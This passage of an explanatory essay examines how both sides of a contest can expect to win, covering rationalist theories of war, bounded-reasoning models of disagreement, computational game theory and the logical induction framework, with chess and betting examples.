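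### Does mutual optimism cause wars?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Political scientists call this the mutual optimism theory. Blainey blamed national moods and the evasion of reality, but many later writers used the theory to explain how rational leaders go to war.

Fearon gives three reasons why two countries might disagree about their chances of winning a war. Emotion may bias their leaders, military analysts may reach different conclusions because war is too complex to work out fully, or each side may have private information. These closely match the three origins of Anna and Ben's confidence. Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational explanation, and he thinks it is incomplete because leaders who know that secrets are causing their disagreement could share those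 secrets, reach a common estimate and find a deal.

His answer is that countries often have reasons to hide or misrepresent what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chance at about even if Japan attacked at once. The excess was therefore close to 0.5. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about this. The case fits the theory, though it can't show that either side reasoned badly. Historians who study the run-up to wars see only contests that both sides chose to fight, and a side is more likely to choose to fight when its estimate of its chances happens to be high.

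Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational countries that are able to settle. Their model has five main assumptions:

- The countries share a prior.
- War is costly.
- Both sides know when war is about to happen.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm.
- Either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that may depend on the facts but not on who asked for it.

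Under these assumptions, war never happens in equilibrium. Like the proof of the no-bet theorem, the proof averages over all the states in which war would happen. On average, the two countries' chances of winning add up to one, and so do their shares of the settlement. They therefore can't both do better by fighting, especially when fighting has costs.

If each player in the dice game can decline to play and has to pay a small fee to take part, players drop out one step at a time, as in the five-signal bet. Players with a 3 or lower decline, so a player with a 4 can at best tie and declines too. A player with a 5 then declines for the same reason. Players with a 6 could then only tie with each other, which isn't worth the fee, so they also decline.

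Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, accept the logic of Fey and Ramsay's model but object to its assumption that either side can impose peace. Suppose two evenly matched countries are contesting a $100 prize and a war would cost each of them $25, so each expects a net $25 from fighting. If the available settlement gives one country $80 and the other $20, the second country would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because the first country chooses the settlement.

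In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, country S makes country D a single offer, and war follows if D rejects it. Suppose the prize is $100, war costs each side $10, and D has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. D knows which it is, but S doesn't. A strong D will accept at least $60, and a weak D at least $30. If S offers $60, it keeps $40 for certain. If it offers $30, it keeps $70 when D is weak but has to fight when D is strong, and then gets only $20 on average. The low offer is better for S if the probability that D is strong is below 60%. Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic when this probability is low enough to justify the low offer, and D optimistic when it is strong, so war happens exactly when both are optimistic.

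But their definition of optimism doesn't match the settlement condition. Suppose D is equally likely to be strong or weak, so S puts its own chance of winning at 45%. A strong D puts its chance at 70%, so the two estimates add up to 1.15. The excess of 0.15 is worth $15 of the $100 prize, which is less than the $20 joint cost of fighting. A split of $62 for D and $38 for S would have suited both better than war, which happens only because S gambled on a low offer. If the probability that D is strong were only 20%, S would put its chance at 54%. The excess would then be worth $24, and no split would suit both S and a strong D better than fighting.

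In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay reply that S is optimistic about its offer rather than about the war. They add that mutual optimism requires both sides to have private information, and that if S is given even a tiny amount, optimism and war no longer match exactly.

The two pairs also disagree about what happens after D rejects S's offer. S then knows that D is strong and would like to offer $60, but the model doesn't allow a second offer. In 2007 Fey and Ramsay argued that this restriction, rather than mutual optimism, causes the war. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if there were more than two possible strengths, S might still prefer to gamble after one rejection. They add that if S could always reopen talks instead of fighting, it would never have to concede anything, so D would be stuck with terms it considers worse than war.

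Slantchev and Tarar's objection is a good reason not to apply the no-bet theorem directly to war. A trader who dislikes a bet can refuse it and keep what they have, but a country can't prevent an attack by declining to fight. Their model doesn't vindicate Blainey's simpler theory, though, because S would want to settle once it had learned from D's refusal.

Fey and Ramsay later studied models in which either side can start a war, and found that even two pessimists may fight. In one example from *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), each country is equally likely to be one of three types, A, B or C. Types A and B are evenly matched with each other and have a 65% chance of beating C. A country of type A that doesn't know its opponent's type puts its chance of winning at 55%. If the prize is $100 and war costs $10, it expects $45 from fighting, which is less than the $50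 it would get in a peaceful settlement. But if types A and B always attack, its own decision matters only when its opponent is C, and against C it expects $55 from fighting. Types A and B therefore do best to attack, and two of them can end up at war although both were pessimistic. The example also has a peaceful equilibrium.

So if the excess is greater than the costs, the two sides can't reach a deal while both keep their estimates. But a war doesn't prove that the excess was that large.

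### Where the common prior matters

Carol's profit and the settlement condition depend only on the two stated chances. They don't require a common prior, and they are the same whether the excess comes from private information, limited computation or bias.

Fearon concludes that rational countries with conflicting estimates must have private information, and that sharing it would remove the disagreement. Both conclusions require a common prior. If the countries' priors differ, they could share everything they know and still disagree too much about their chances of winning to reach a deal.

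In Fey and Ramsay's proof, the common prior ensures that the two countries' average chances of winning add up to one. If each country used its own prior to calculate its average, the sum could exceed one. Suppose both countries are firmly convinced they have a 70% chance of winning, a settlement would split $100 evenly, and war costs each side $10. Each expects $60 from fighting and $50 from settling, so both choose war, even though either could have prevented it.

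Slantchev and Tarar's model also has a common prior, since both countries start with the same probability that D is strong. If that probability is 50%, S always estimates its chance of winning at 45%, and D's estimates of its own chance average 55% over many disputes. Both sides are calibrated and their estimates add up to 100% on average, but wars still happen.

Fey and Ramsay also extended their 2007 theorem to countries that process information badly. A country might ignore bad news, for example, or fail to draw conclusions from the absence of a warning. War is still impossible as long as each country never rules out the true state and its information sets are nested, meaning that if two of them overlap, one contains the other.

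They show by example that war can happen when the sets overlap in other ways. The countries fight in three states, whose probabilities are in the ratio 2:3:2, and country 1 wins only in the middle one. In the first state it can rule out only the third, and in the third only the first, so in both it puts its chance of winning at 3/5. In the middle state it knows that it will win. Country 2 can't tell the three states apart and puts its own chance at 4/7. The two chances therefore sum to more than 1 by at least 6/35, or about 0.17, in every state in which they fight, and a small enough cost won't deter them. Country 1 fails the averaging test badly because it counts the middle state as possible in both of the others. Over the three states it claims an average chance of 77% but wins only 43% of the time.

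Fey and Ramsay prove that for any game between countries that share a prior but process information badly, there is an equivalent game between fully rational countries with different priors, and vice versa. Observers therefore can't tell from countries' choices in a crisis whether they process information badly or have different priors. But even the countries that process information badly in these models calculate their chances exactly from the states they consider possible, which a chess player who runs out of time cannot do.

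## How can limited computation make both players of the same game expect to win?

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed that in games like chess, where nothing is hidden, either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Real players don't know which of these is true, and two of them can look at the same position and both think they are winning.

### Looking different distances ahead

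A chess player who can't follow every line to its end can look a few moves ahead and count the material there, with 3 points for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Suppose material is level, Anna and Ben are about to trade pieces, and each capture is the only sensible move.

| Captures examined | Last capture | Anna's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna takes a bishop | 3 |
| 2 | Ben takes a rook | −2 |
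| 3 | Anna takes a rook | 3 |
| 4 | Ben takes a queen | −6 |

Ben looks two captures ahead and sees that he is 2 points up. Anna looks three captures ahead and sees that she is 3 points up. If both treat a lead of this size as a 70% chance of winning, their probabilities add up to 1.4, an excess of 0.4, though neither has miscounted. Anna has seen everything Ben has seen and one capture more, yet after the fourth capture Ben appears to be ahead. After a fifth, Anna might be ahead again.

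More thinking time would help in this position, but its benefit for chess in general is limited. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied a version of chess on boards of any size, without the fifty-move rule. They proved that deciding who can force a win is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every position in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's width, and this doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. But the result concerns the hardest positions on ever larger boards, so it doesn't establish how hard a particular position on an ordinary board is. The obstacle on an ordinary board is the number of steps, which Aaronson put at roughly 10^60.

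### Probabilities that change by thought alone

When Anna examines the fourth capture, her estimate might fall from 70% to 10%, although she has observed nothing new. The standard model cannot represent this change, because it assumes that a player changes an estimate only after learning something that rules out some of the possible states. Anna and Ben could see from the start exactly which position they were in, so there were no other states to rule out.

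The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic" probabilities, and used computer chess as an example. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking made a related proposal that the rules of probability should refer to what a person has worked out so far, rather than to everything that logic implies. On this view, a claim remains possible for Anna until she knows it is false. She can give a 70% chance to a win that doesn't exist, and she has to revise the number only when she finds the refutation.

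Neither idea determines which number Anna should start with, and logical induction is an attempt to fill that gap. But both ideas explain how two careful players can hold incompatible estimates of the same position, because each has done different thinking, much as two poker players have seen different cards.

Unlike a card, which Anna can show Ben in a second, her analysis helps him only if he checks it or trusts it. Ben's bare announcement of 70% is also harder to interpret than a poker player's. Anna can list the hands that would make a perfect card player say 70%. To learn as much from Ben's estimate of a chess position, she would have to know how often his method of analysis gives 70% in positions he goes on to lose.

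### When no proof turns up

The first of two formal accounts of mutual confidence concerns players who miss what a signal implies. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, written in 1989, Geanakoplos (2021) points out that Anna knows a claim is true if she finds a proof of it, but doesn't know it is false if she finds none. A perfect Bayesian who was sure of finding any proof that existed would treat the failure to find one as decisive. Geanakoplos compares this reasoner to Sherlock Holmes, who noticed that the dog did nothing in the night, and most real people to Dr Watson, who failed to notice.

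Geanakoplos gives each player a list of the states they consider possible at each true state. These lists can overlap, unlike the cells of an information partition, so the information is called non-partitional. The player infers nothing further from having a particular list and averages over its states using the prior.

We can interpret one of his examples, which has three states, as a chess position. Ben has two possible attacks, and at most one works. Anna loses if either works and wins otherwise. She finds a proof that an attack fails whenever it does, but if an attack works, she finds no proof and thinks no more about it. Ben doesn't analyse the position. Both players have the same prior.

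| State | Prior probability | States Anna considers possible | Anna's estimate of her own chance | Ben's estimate of his own chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack works | 2/7 | First works, or neither | 3/5 | 4/7 |
| Neither works | 3/7 | Neither | 1 | 4/7 |
| Second attack works | 2/7 | Second works, or neither | 3/5 | 4/7 |

Fey and Ramsay's example of a war between countries that process information badly has the same probabilities, and this game shows how limited analysis could produce them. Both players expect to win in every state, so they always accept a bet at even money. Anna wins only three times in seven, so she loses about 14 cents per dollar staked, even though she always knows more than Ben. If she had done no analysis, she would have put her chance at 3/7 and refused the bet. Her analysis leaves her worse off, which could not happen on average to a perfect Bayesian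 who learned more.

Anna's habit of ignoring failed searches doesn't always let Ben profit by betting against her. Suppose there is only one attack, and it works half the time. When it fails, she knows she will win, and when it works, she puts her chance at 50%. Her estimates average 75% but she wins only 50% of the time, so she fails the averaging test. Still, no bet gives Ben a profit. If the odds are even or better for Anna, she bets every time and at least breaks even. If they are worse, she bets only when she has a proof she will win, so Ben loses every bet she takes.

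Geanakoplos proves exactly which conditions on players' reasoning rule out such bets in equilibrium. Players won't make these bets if they never rule out the true state, if whatever they know in one state is also known to them in every state they consider possible there, and if their lists are nested in Fey and Ramsay's sense. With two attacks, Anna breaks only the last condition, because her lists for the first and third states overlap at "neither works" but neither contains the other.

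We can naturally interpret nesting as working through questions in a fixed order. Suppose Anna always studies the first attack before the second, and stops as soon as she fails to refute one. She does better with less analysis, as long as she always keeps to this order. When the first attack works, she now learns nothing, puts her chance at 3/7, and declines the bet. She accepts in the other two states and makes a profit, so Ben won't offer the bet.

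The no-bet theorem and the agreement theorem both hold for perfect reasoners, but only the agreement theorem holds in the two-attack game. The no-bet theorem fails because the bet is common knowledge. The agreement theorem needs weaker conditions, which Anna's lists satisfy. Ben knows that Anna expects to win, but he never knows her exact estimate, which is 3/5 in some states and 1 in another. If she said "3/5" aloud and Ben understood her method, he could infer that one of his attacks works. Two bounded players may therefore be able to keep up a bet while they only say "I accept", even if they couldn't keep it up after exchanging numbers.

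### Disagreeing about average errors

In Geanakoplos's model, Anna misses implications in an orderly way and then calculates her chances perfectly. But chess players also miscalculate. Robin Hanson allowed for errors of any kind in his 1997 doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, and published a later version as *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). His "Bayesian wannabes" share a prior and want to reason perfectly from it but lack the computing power. Their estimates can be wrong by any amount, and the error can differ from state to state.

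Let X be 1 if Anna wins and 0 if Ben wins. Suppose Anna estimates X at 0.7 and Ben at 0.3, and let D be the set of states in which they disagree by at least 0.4 and agree that they do. In the simplest case, both players can always tell whether the current state is in D, and the proof goes as follows.

1. Consider a perfect reasoner who has only Anna's information. Averaged over D, this reasoner's estimates of X equal Anna's true chance of winning in D, which we can call w. A perfect reasoner with Ben's information would also average w, because the prior is the same.
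2. Anna's actual estimates average w + e_A, where e_A is her average error over D. Ben's average w + e_B.
3. In every state in D, Anna's estimate is at least 0.4 above Ben's. Subtracting one average from the other therefore gives e_A − e_B ≥ 0.4.
4. Each player believes that their own average error is zero. If Anna thought that her estimates were 0.1 too high on average, she would lower them by 0.1.
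5. Suppose Anna understands step 3. Since she thinks that e_A is zero, she has to conclude that e_B is −0.4 or lower. Ben thinks that e_B is zero.

So Anna and Ben, who disagree about the game, also disagree by at least 0.4 about Ben's average error. That error is the same in every state in D, so Anna's and Ben's private observations give no information about it. Anyone with enough computing power could calculate it from the prior and a description of how the two players reason. Hanson compares this disagreement to one between two people who agree about the size of a gold coin and the price of gold, but value the coin differently because they use different approximations of π. He concludes that when agents like these knowingly disagree, differences in information can't be the fundamental reason.

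Anna's average error is her overclaim from the averaging test, and Ben's overclaim about his own chance is −e_B, so by step 3 the two overclaims add up to the average excess. Hanson shows that players who understand this and trust themselves must disagree about who is overclaiming. Anna and Ben could settle that question without any impossible calculation if they had a long record of similar disputes.

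The full theorem allows for players who sometimes wrongly think they are in D. If each is right about this with probability at least p, and both still think their own average error is zero, then their estimates of Ben's average error must differ by at least p × 0.4 − 2(1 − p). At 95% accuracy this is 0.28. Below about 83% it is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any disagreement and is of little use for players who only vaguely understand each other's views.

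The theorem also doesn't show which player is wrong, or that either is being unreasonable. Hanson thought it unclear whether rational agents could knowingly disagree about a calculation. He asked whether some other simple consistency condition would rule out such disagreement, and whether both players would gain from a deal in which one paid the other and they adopted an intermediate estimate. He assumed a common prior throughout.

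One of the two conditions on the players, that each believes their own average error is zero, is fairly mild. A player who keeps saying 70% after admitting it is too high isn't trying to be accurate. The condition in step 5 is more demanding, since many chess players have never asked themselves what a disagreement implies about average errors. Aaronson later designed a conversation that leads to agreement and that agents with limited computing power can simulate, so the theorem doesn't imply that bounded players must keep disagreeing.

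### The factoring game

A player who is certain to win in theory can lose in practice because computation is limited. In *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai introduced a game in which Anna names a whole number and Ben wins if he can find its prime factors. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, and Ben can find it by trying every possible divisor, so in theory he always wins. In practice, Anna can pick a random number with thousands of digits, and Ben will run out of time.

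If Ben relies on the value of the game and Anna relies on experience, both will be almost certain of winning, and the excess will be close to its maximum of 1. But limited computation hasn't created any extra chances of winning. Suppose the game has a fixed time limit, so each player can store and run only a finite number of programs. The game restricted to those programs is still zero-sum, so by the minimax theorem it has its own value, and the chances of winning that Anna and Ben can secure still add up to 100%. The time limit has shifted nearly all of that from Ben to Anna, but Ben is still using the value of the game without the limit.

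A fixed time limit is a crude way to represent limited computation, because if Ben needs 101 seconds and the limit is 100, he loses everything. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) instead uses payoffs that shrink gradually. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, but each step of a player's own computing reduces that player's payoff by a small fraction, ε for Anna and δ for Ben. The fraction is smaller for a player with a faster computer. If a payoff halves every second, for example, a machine that performs a million steps a second reduces it by roughly one millionth per step. The model makes Ben the more patient player by setting δ = ε^c, where c is greater than 1.

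If ε = 10^−6 and c = 2, then δ = 10^−12. Anna can write down a random number of about 50,000 binary digits, which reduces the value of her prize by about 5% if each digit takes one step. Ben can get 1 by giving up at once. To do better by factoring the number, he would have to finish within about 0.7 trillion steps, because after that a prize of 2 is worth less than 1. No published method for ordinary computers can factor numbers of this size nearly that fast.

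Fortnow and Santhanam study what happens as computers get faster and both fractions approach zero. They look for equilibria, which are pairs of programs where neither player would gain in the limit by switching to another fixed program. If a fast algorithm (one whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of digits) can factor nearly all the numbers that Anna could quickly generate, Ben wins in every equilibrium, provided c is large enough. If Anna can quickly generate numbers that defeat every fast algorithm, there is an equilibrium in which she sends one of them and Ben gives up. The proof is by contradiction. If some program made trying worthwhile for Ben, it could be converted into a fast factoring algorithm.

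Even when factoring is hard, the game has a second equilibrium, in which Ben wins. Anna sends the number 2, and Ben runs a program that would factor any number, however long it took. Anna gains nothing by sending a huge number, because the program would eventually factor it. Ben would lose nearly all of his own prize in the time that took, so he would be foolish to run the program to the end. A zero-sum game couldn't have equilibria with different winners, but discounting has made this game non-zero-sum, so each player can point to an equilibrium in which they win. Fortnow and Santhanam favour Anna's, because she moves first and can choose between them.

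The winner also depends on whether players can use a different program, of any size, for each discount rate. If they can, Ben can store a table of all the numbers Anna might send, with their factors, and look up the answer. Under this stricter definition of equilibrium, Ben wins even if factoring is hard. But his table grows exponentially as ε shrinks, so he could never build it for small ε.

### How safe is the assumption that factoring is hard?

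Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A proof that no fast algorithm exists would also settle a famous open question in computer science by showing that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Researchers believe factoring is hard because many years of attempts to find a fast method for ordinary computers have failed. The assumption also depends on the type of machine. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast factoring algorithm for quantum computers, so Ben would win if he had a large enough one.

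Anna's advantage therefore depends on the factoring algorithms known today. A new one could turn her from a near-certain winner into a near-certain loser without any change in the rules. Generalised chess on large boards is different, because no discovery can produce a fast algorithm for it.

Disagreement about the assumption can itself make both players confident. Suppose Ben has published a new factoring algorithm that works well on short numbers, and nobody has worked out how its running time grows. He gives it a 70% chance of factoring Anna's number in time. She gives it 10%, since earlier algorithms of this sort slowed down badly on long numbers, so she puts her own chance of winning at 90%. Their estimates sum to 1.6, an excess of 0.6. Both have read the same code, and the code and the number determine the answer, so they are disagreeing about a calculation, as in Hanson's theorem.

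### Paying to think

Fortnow and Santhanam shrink the prize as a player computes. Another approach is to subtract the cost of computing from the player's payoff. In an example from Ben-Sasson and colleagues, two people about to play computer chess for $100,000 must each choose between program A, which costs $10,000, and program B, which costs $50,000. The table shows White's chance of winning, ignoring draws.

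| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 55% | 13% |
| White buys B | 93% | 51% |

White is the favourite whenever both players buy the same program, and both face the same prices. Buying B instead of A raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, which isn't enough to justify the extra $40,000, but it raises Black's by 42 points, which is enough. White therefore buys A, Black buys B, and Black wins 87% of the time. A White player who assumed the two programs would be evenly matched would expect to win at least 51% of the time, while a Black player who had considered the prices would expect to win 87%. The excess would be at least 0.38, and the error would be entirely White's.

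Because of the costs, this game is no longer zero-sum, even after adjusting for the size of the prize. Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that a form of the minimax theorem still holds. If each player paid the cost of their program to the opponent instead of to a shop, the total payoff would always be $100,000, so the minimax theorem would apply. This change would not affect anyone's decisions, because White would still pay the same price for each program, and the money White received would depend only on what Black bought. The imaginary game has a value of $53,000 to White. In the real game, White can guarantee this amount minus the cost of Black's program, or $3,000 if Black buys B. Black can guarantee the remaining $47,000 minus the cost of White's program, or $37,000 if White buys A.

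Any equilibrium strategy for White forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for Black, just as in a zero-sum game. The proof requires each player's cost to depend only on that player's own choice. It would fail if players paid for their programs by the minute, because an opponent could then increase a player's cost by prolonging the game.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors that has no equilibrium. A player loses 1 point for using a program that always makes the same move and 2 points for using one that chooses at random. Without these deductions, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. But whatever program Ben uses, some fixed move does at least as well against it as any random choice, and has a smaller deduction. So Anna won't randomise, and for the same reason neither will Ben.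 If both play fixed moves, though, at least one of them would do better by switching to a different move.

The two results are compatible because they assume different penalties for computation. Ben-Sasson and colleagues give a random choice the average penalty of the strategies it mixes, so a mixture of three moves with a penalty of 1 each also has a penalty of 1, and the usual equilibrium remains. Halpern and Pass add a penalty for the mixing itself. They also show that an equilibrium does exist under natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no extra penalty.

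Without an equilibrium, there is no pair of plans that both players could predict correctly and still want to follow. If Anna is sure that Ben will play rock, she expects to win with paper, and if Ben is sure that Anna will play paper, he expects to win with scissors. At least one of them must be wrong about the other's plan or have failed to choose the best reply to it.

Reducing payoffs as players spend more time computing can also create an equilibrium where there was none. Fortnow and Santhanam consider a game in which each player names a whole number and whoever names the larger one wins the pot. In ordinary game theory, this game has no equilibrium, because a player can always beat the opponent's number by naming a larger one. When the pot loses value over time, there is an equilibrium in which both players spend so long writing down enormous numbers that the pot is worth almost nothing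 to either of them.

All these models penalize players for computation, but they assume that the players already know how much computation each program uses and how well it performs. Halpern and Pass state that they don't penalize players for working out which program is best. This omission matters in their example of a guessing game, where a player sees a large odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. For any given number, the winning program that uses the least computation just prints the right word, and the difficulty is knowing which word that is. Halpern and Pass suggest treating "prime" and "composite" as two possible states of the world, each with a prior probability. The player can then decide sensibly whether to guess, but the model doesn't explain where those probabilities should come from.

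## How can a bounded reasoner put odds on a contest that logic has already decided?

A chess player without time to work out whether White can force a win still needs a probability for it, even though logic has already fixed the answer. For a single position, it is hard to say why 60% would be a better answer than 30%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider a reasoner who faces an endless supply of such questions and learns the answers slowly. In their theory, logical induction, they judge the whole stream of probabilities by whether anyone with limited computing power could keep making money by betting against it.

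### A list of game positions

Suppose a program generates an endless list of chess positions on boards that gradually get larger. The sentence "White wins position n" means that White can force a win from the nth position. The program can write down position n quickly, but a full search for the winner takes until day 2^n. The search finishes on day 1,024 for position 10, after about a million days for position 20, and after about a trillion days for position 40.

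A deductive process is anything that publishes proved sentences over time. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, one for each day, each containing the one before. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a public database. For the list of positions, the deductive process is a solver that publishes either "White wins position n" or its negation by day 2^n.

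Every day, the reasoner gives each sentence a price between $0 and $1, which is also its probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If "White wins position 40" costs 60 cents on day 40, the reasoner gives White a 60% chance and has to buy or sell shares at that price.

### Traders and plausible worlds

A trader is a program that places orders to buy or sell shares based on all the prices so far, including today's. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Such a trader can count material or look a few moves ahead, but it can't keep searching position n to the end by day n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. For example, it can buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents and then gradually start to sell, but it can't switch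 from buying one share to selling one as soon as the price reaches 50 cents.

Many of a trader's shares will be in positions the solver hasn't settled, so the value of those shares is uncertain. A plausible world on a given day is any way of labelling all sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the solver has published by then. On day 40, White wins position 40 in some plausible worlds and not in others, although one of these outcomes is logically impossible. A trader's worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value its shares would have if that world were the real one.

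Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in "White wins position 40" at 20 cents each and 10 shares in "White wins position 41" at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the solver proves that White wins at least one of the two positions, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world. The trader has gained at least $5, even though the solver hasn't settled either position. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the theory needs plausible worlds. In a simpler market that paid out only when a proof appeared, prices would estimate how likely a sentence is to be provable. If neither a sentence nor its negation were provable, both prices should be zero instead of adding up to $1.

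A trader exploits the market if its worth never falls below some fixed amount, on any day and in any world plausible on that day, but has no upper limit. Suppose the solver proves on day 8 that White wins position 3, but the price of that sentence stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $3.50 by day 7, which is the most it could lose. From day 8 it gains 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market. A trader that makes a profit on 10 shares, then on 100, then on 1,000, and so on, doesn't exploit the market if it risks more each time, because its possible losses have no limit.

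A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is a computable process whose prices meet this criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every deductive process. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same idea, presents logical induction as a partial solution to the problem of logical non-omniscience.

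The criterion relaxes the standard set by an old argument for ordinary probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a bookmaker could extract a sure profit from anyone whose probabilities broke the rules. Bounded reasoners can't meet that standard, because a bookmaker can beat them by knowing one theorem that they don't. The criterion considers only bookmakers who have limited computing time and take limited risks.

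### Finding the prices

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues give for a logical inductor has four steps.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trades that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.
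2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader whose orders it scales down, so that the copy can't lose more than $b in any plausible world.
3. **Combine them.** The algorithm multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b) and adds all the orders together. Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active at once. The combined trader can't lose more than $2, because the budgets add up to $2 after this scaling.
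4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm finds prices for day n at which the combined trader's orders gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world.

If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. Suppose that trader 10 always risks less than $5 and gains without limit. Its copy with a $5 budget makes the same trades. The combined trader receives 1/2^15 of that copy's gains, minus at most $2 in losses from the others, so its gains are also unlimited. But by step 4, the combined trader's total gains can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

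In step 4, the algorithm chooses prices to suit the combined trader's orders, which themselves depend on the prices. A fixed-point argument shows that suitable prices exist. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, the combined trader orders 3 − 5p shares in "White wins position 40", where a negative number means selling, and that a rule adds this number to the price, stopping at $0 or $1. At 50 cents the trader buys half a share, so the rule raises the price to $1. At 70 cents it sells half a share, so the rule lowers the price to 20 cents. At 60 cents it doesn't trade, so the rule leaves the price unchanged.

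With many sentences, the rule adjusts all the prices at once. The rule is continuous and always gives prices between $0 and $1, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. The traders' orders must be continuous for this to work. At those prices, the combined trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, so it can't make a profit in any world. The algorithm tries sets of fractions as prices until it finds a set that is close enough.

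### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Suppose White is a rook up in every tenth position and can force a win in all of them. Nobody has a general proof of this, so the solver has to search each position separately. For these positions, the inductor's price on day n for the claim that White wins position n still approaches $1 as n grows. The same holds for any sequence of provable sentences that a program can write down efficiently, however long the proofs are.

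To prove this, suppose that the price on the relevant day fell below 90 cents infinitely often. Consider a trader that acts only on the days of the rook-up positions and follows these rules:

- It buys nothing at 95 cents or more, buys as much as it can at 90 cents or less, and scales its purchases smoothly in between.
- It never holds more than one unsettled share in total, counting fractions of shares.
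- Each day it spends a limited number of steps checking which of its shares the solver has settled. It may find out late, but it always finds out eventually.

Each share costs at most 95 cents and eventually proves to be worth $1, so the trader gains at least 5 cents per share. It also never stops buying. If it bought less than half a share in total after some date, all its earlier shares would eventually be settled, leaving room for more than half a share. It would then buy that much the next time the price fell below 90 cents, contradicting the assumption. Its total gains therefore have no limit, although it never risks more than 95 cents on unsettled shares. This means the trader exploits the market. But it is efficiently computable, and no efficiently computable trader can exploit a logical inductor. So the price can fall below 90 cents only finitely many times, and the same argument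 works for any other price below $1.

The algorithm doesn't have to be told that rooks matter, because its list of traders already includes the one in this proof. The list also includes traders that bet against White, and the prices have to withstand all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

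### Prices that behave like probabilities

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of "White wins position 40" kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, and its profits would grow without limit.

The limiting prices are also coherent: they obey the laws of probability. Provable sentences go to $1 and refutable ones to $0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. For the list of positions, this is a weak guarantee, because a program could price every sentence at zero until the solver proved it, then switch to $1. Its prices would be right about every position in the limit but useless as odds.

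More usefully, the prices start to respect logical relationships early. The day-n prices of "White wins position n" and "White does not win position n" add up to a sum that approaches $1 as n grows. If the sum kept exceeding $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each, as Carol did with her tickets, and make at least 5 cents every time. The amount by which a single inductor's probabilities for the two sides exceed 1 therefore shrinks to zero, even when the solver is far from finding the winner. Likewise, if White wins exactly three positions in every group of seven, the sum of the inductor's probabilities for each group will approach three, even if it can't tell which three White wins.

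### When no quick method predicts the winner

Suppose that White wins 60% of the remaining positions, and that no quick method can pick out positions where White wins more or less often than that. The inductor's price for position n on day n then approaches 60 cents. If it stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share each day and make an average profit of 10 cents per share.

The exact condition is that the positions are pseudorandom with frequency 60%. This means that White's weighted share of wins tends to 60% under every weighting that an efficient program can calculate, including weightings that depend continuously on the inductor's prices. A weighting gives each position a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The condition is relative to computing power, because a program with enough time could solve each position.

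The same result covers frequencies that vary between kinds of position. If White wins 80% of the positions in which it is a pawn up and half of the others, and no other quick test helps predict the winner, the prices will approach 80 cents for the first kind and 50 cents for the second. Chess players who rely on rules of thumb do much the same. The theorem doesn't give the number of positions the inductor would need to learn these rates.

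### Bias and track records

The inductor's prices are also unbiased in the long run, but the guarantee depends on when the outcomes become known. For any efficiently calculated weighting, the weighted average of the price minus the outcome (1 if White wins, 0 otherwise) comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to zero. For example, if White's win rate among positions priced at around 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%.

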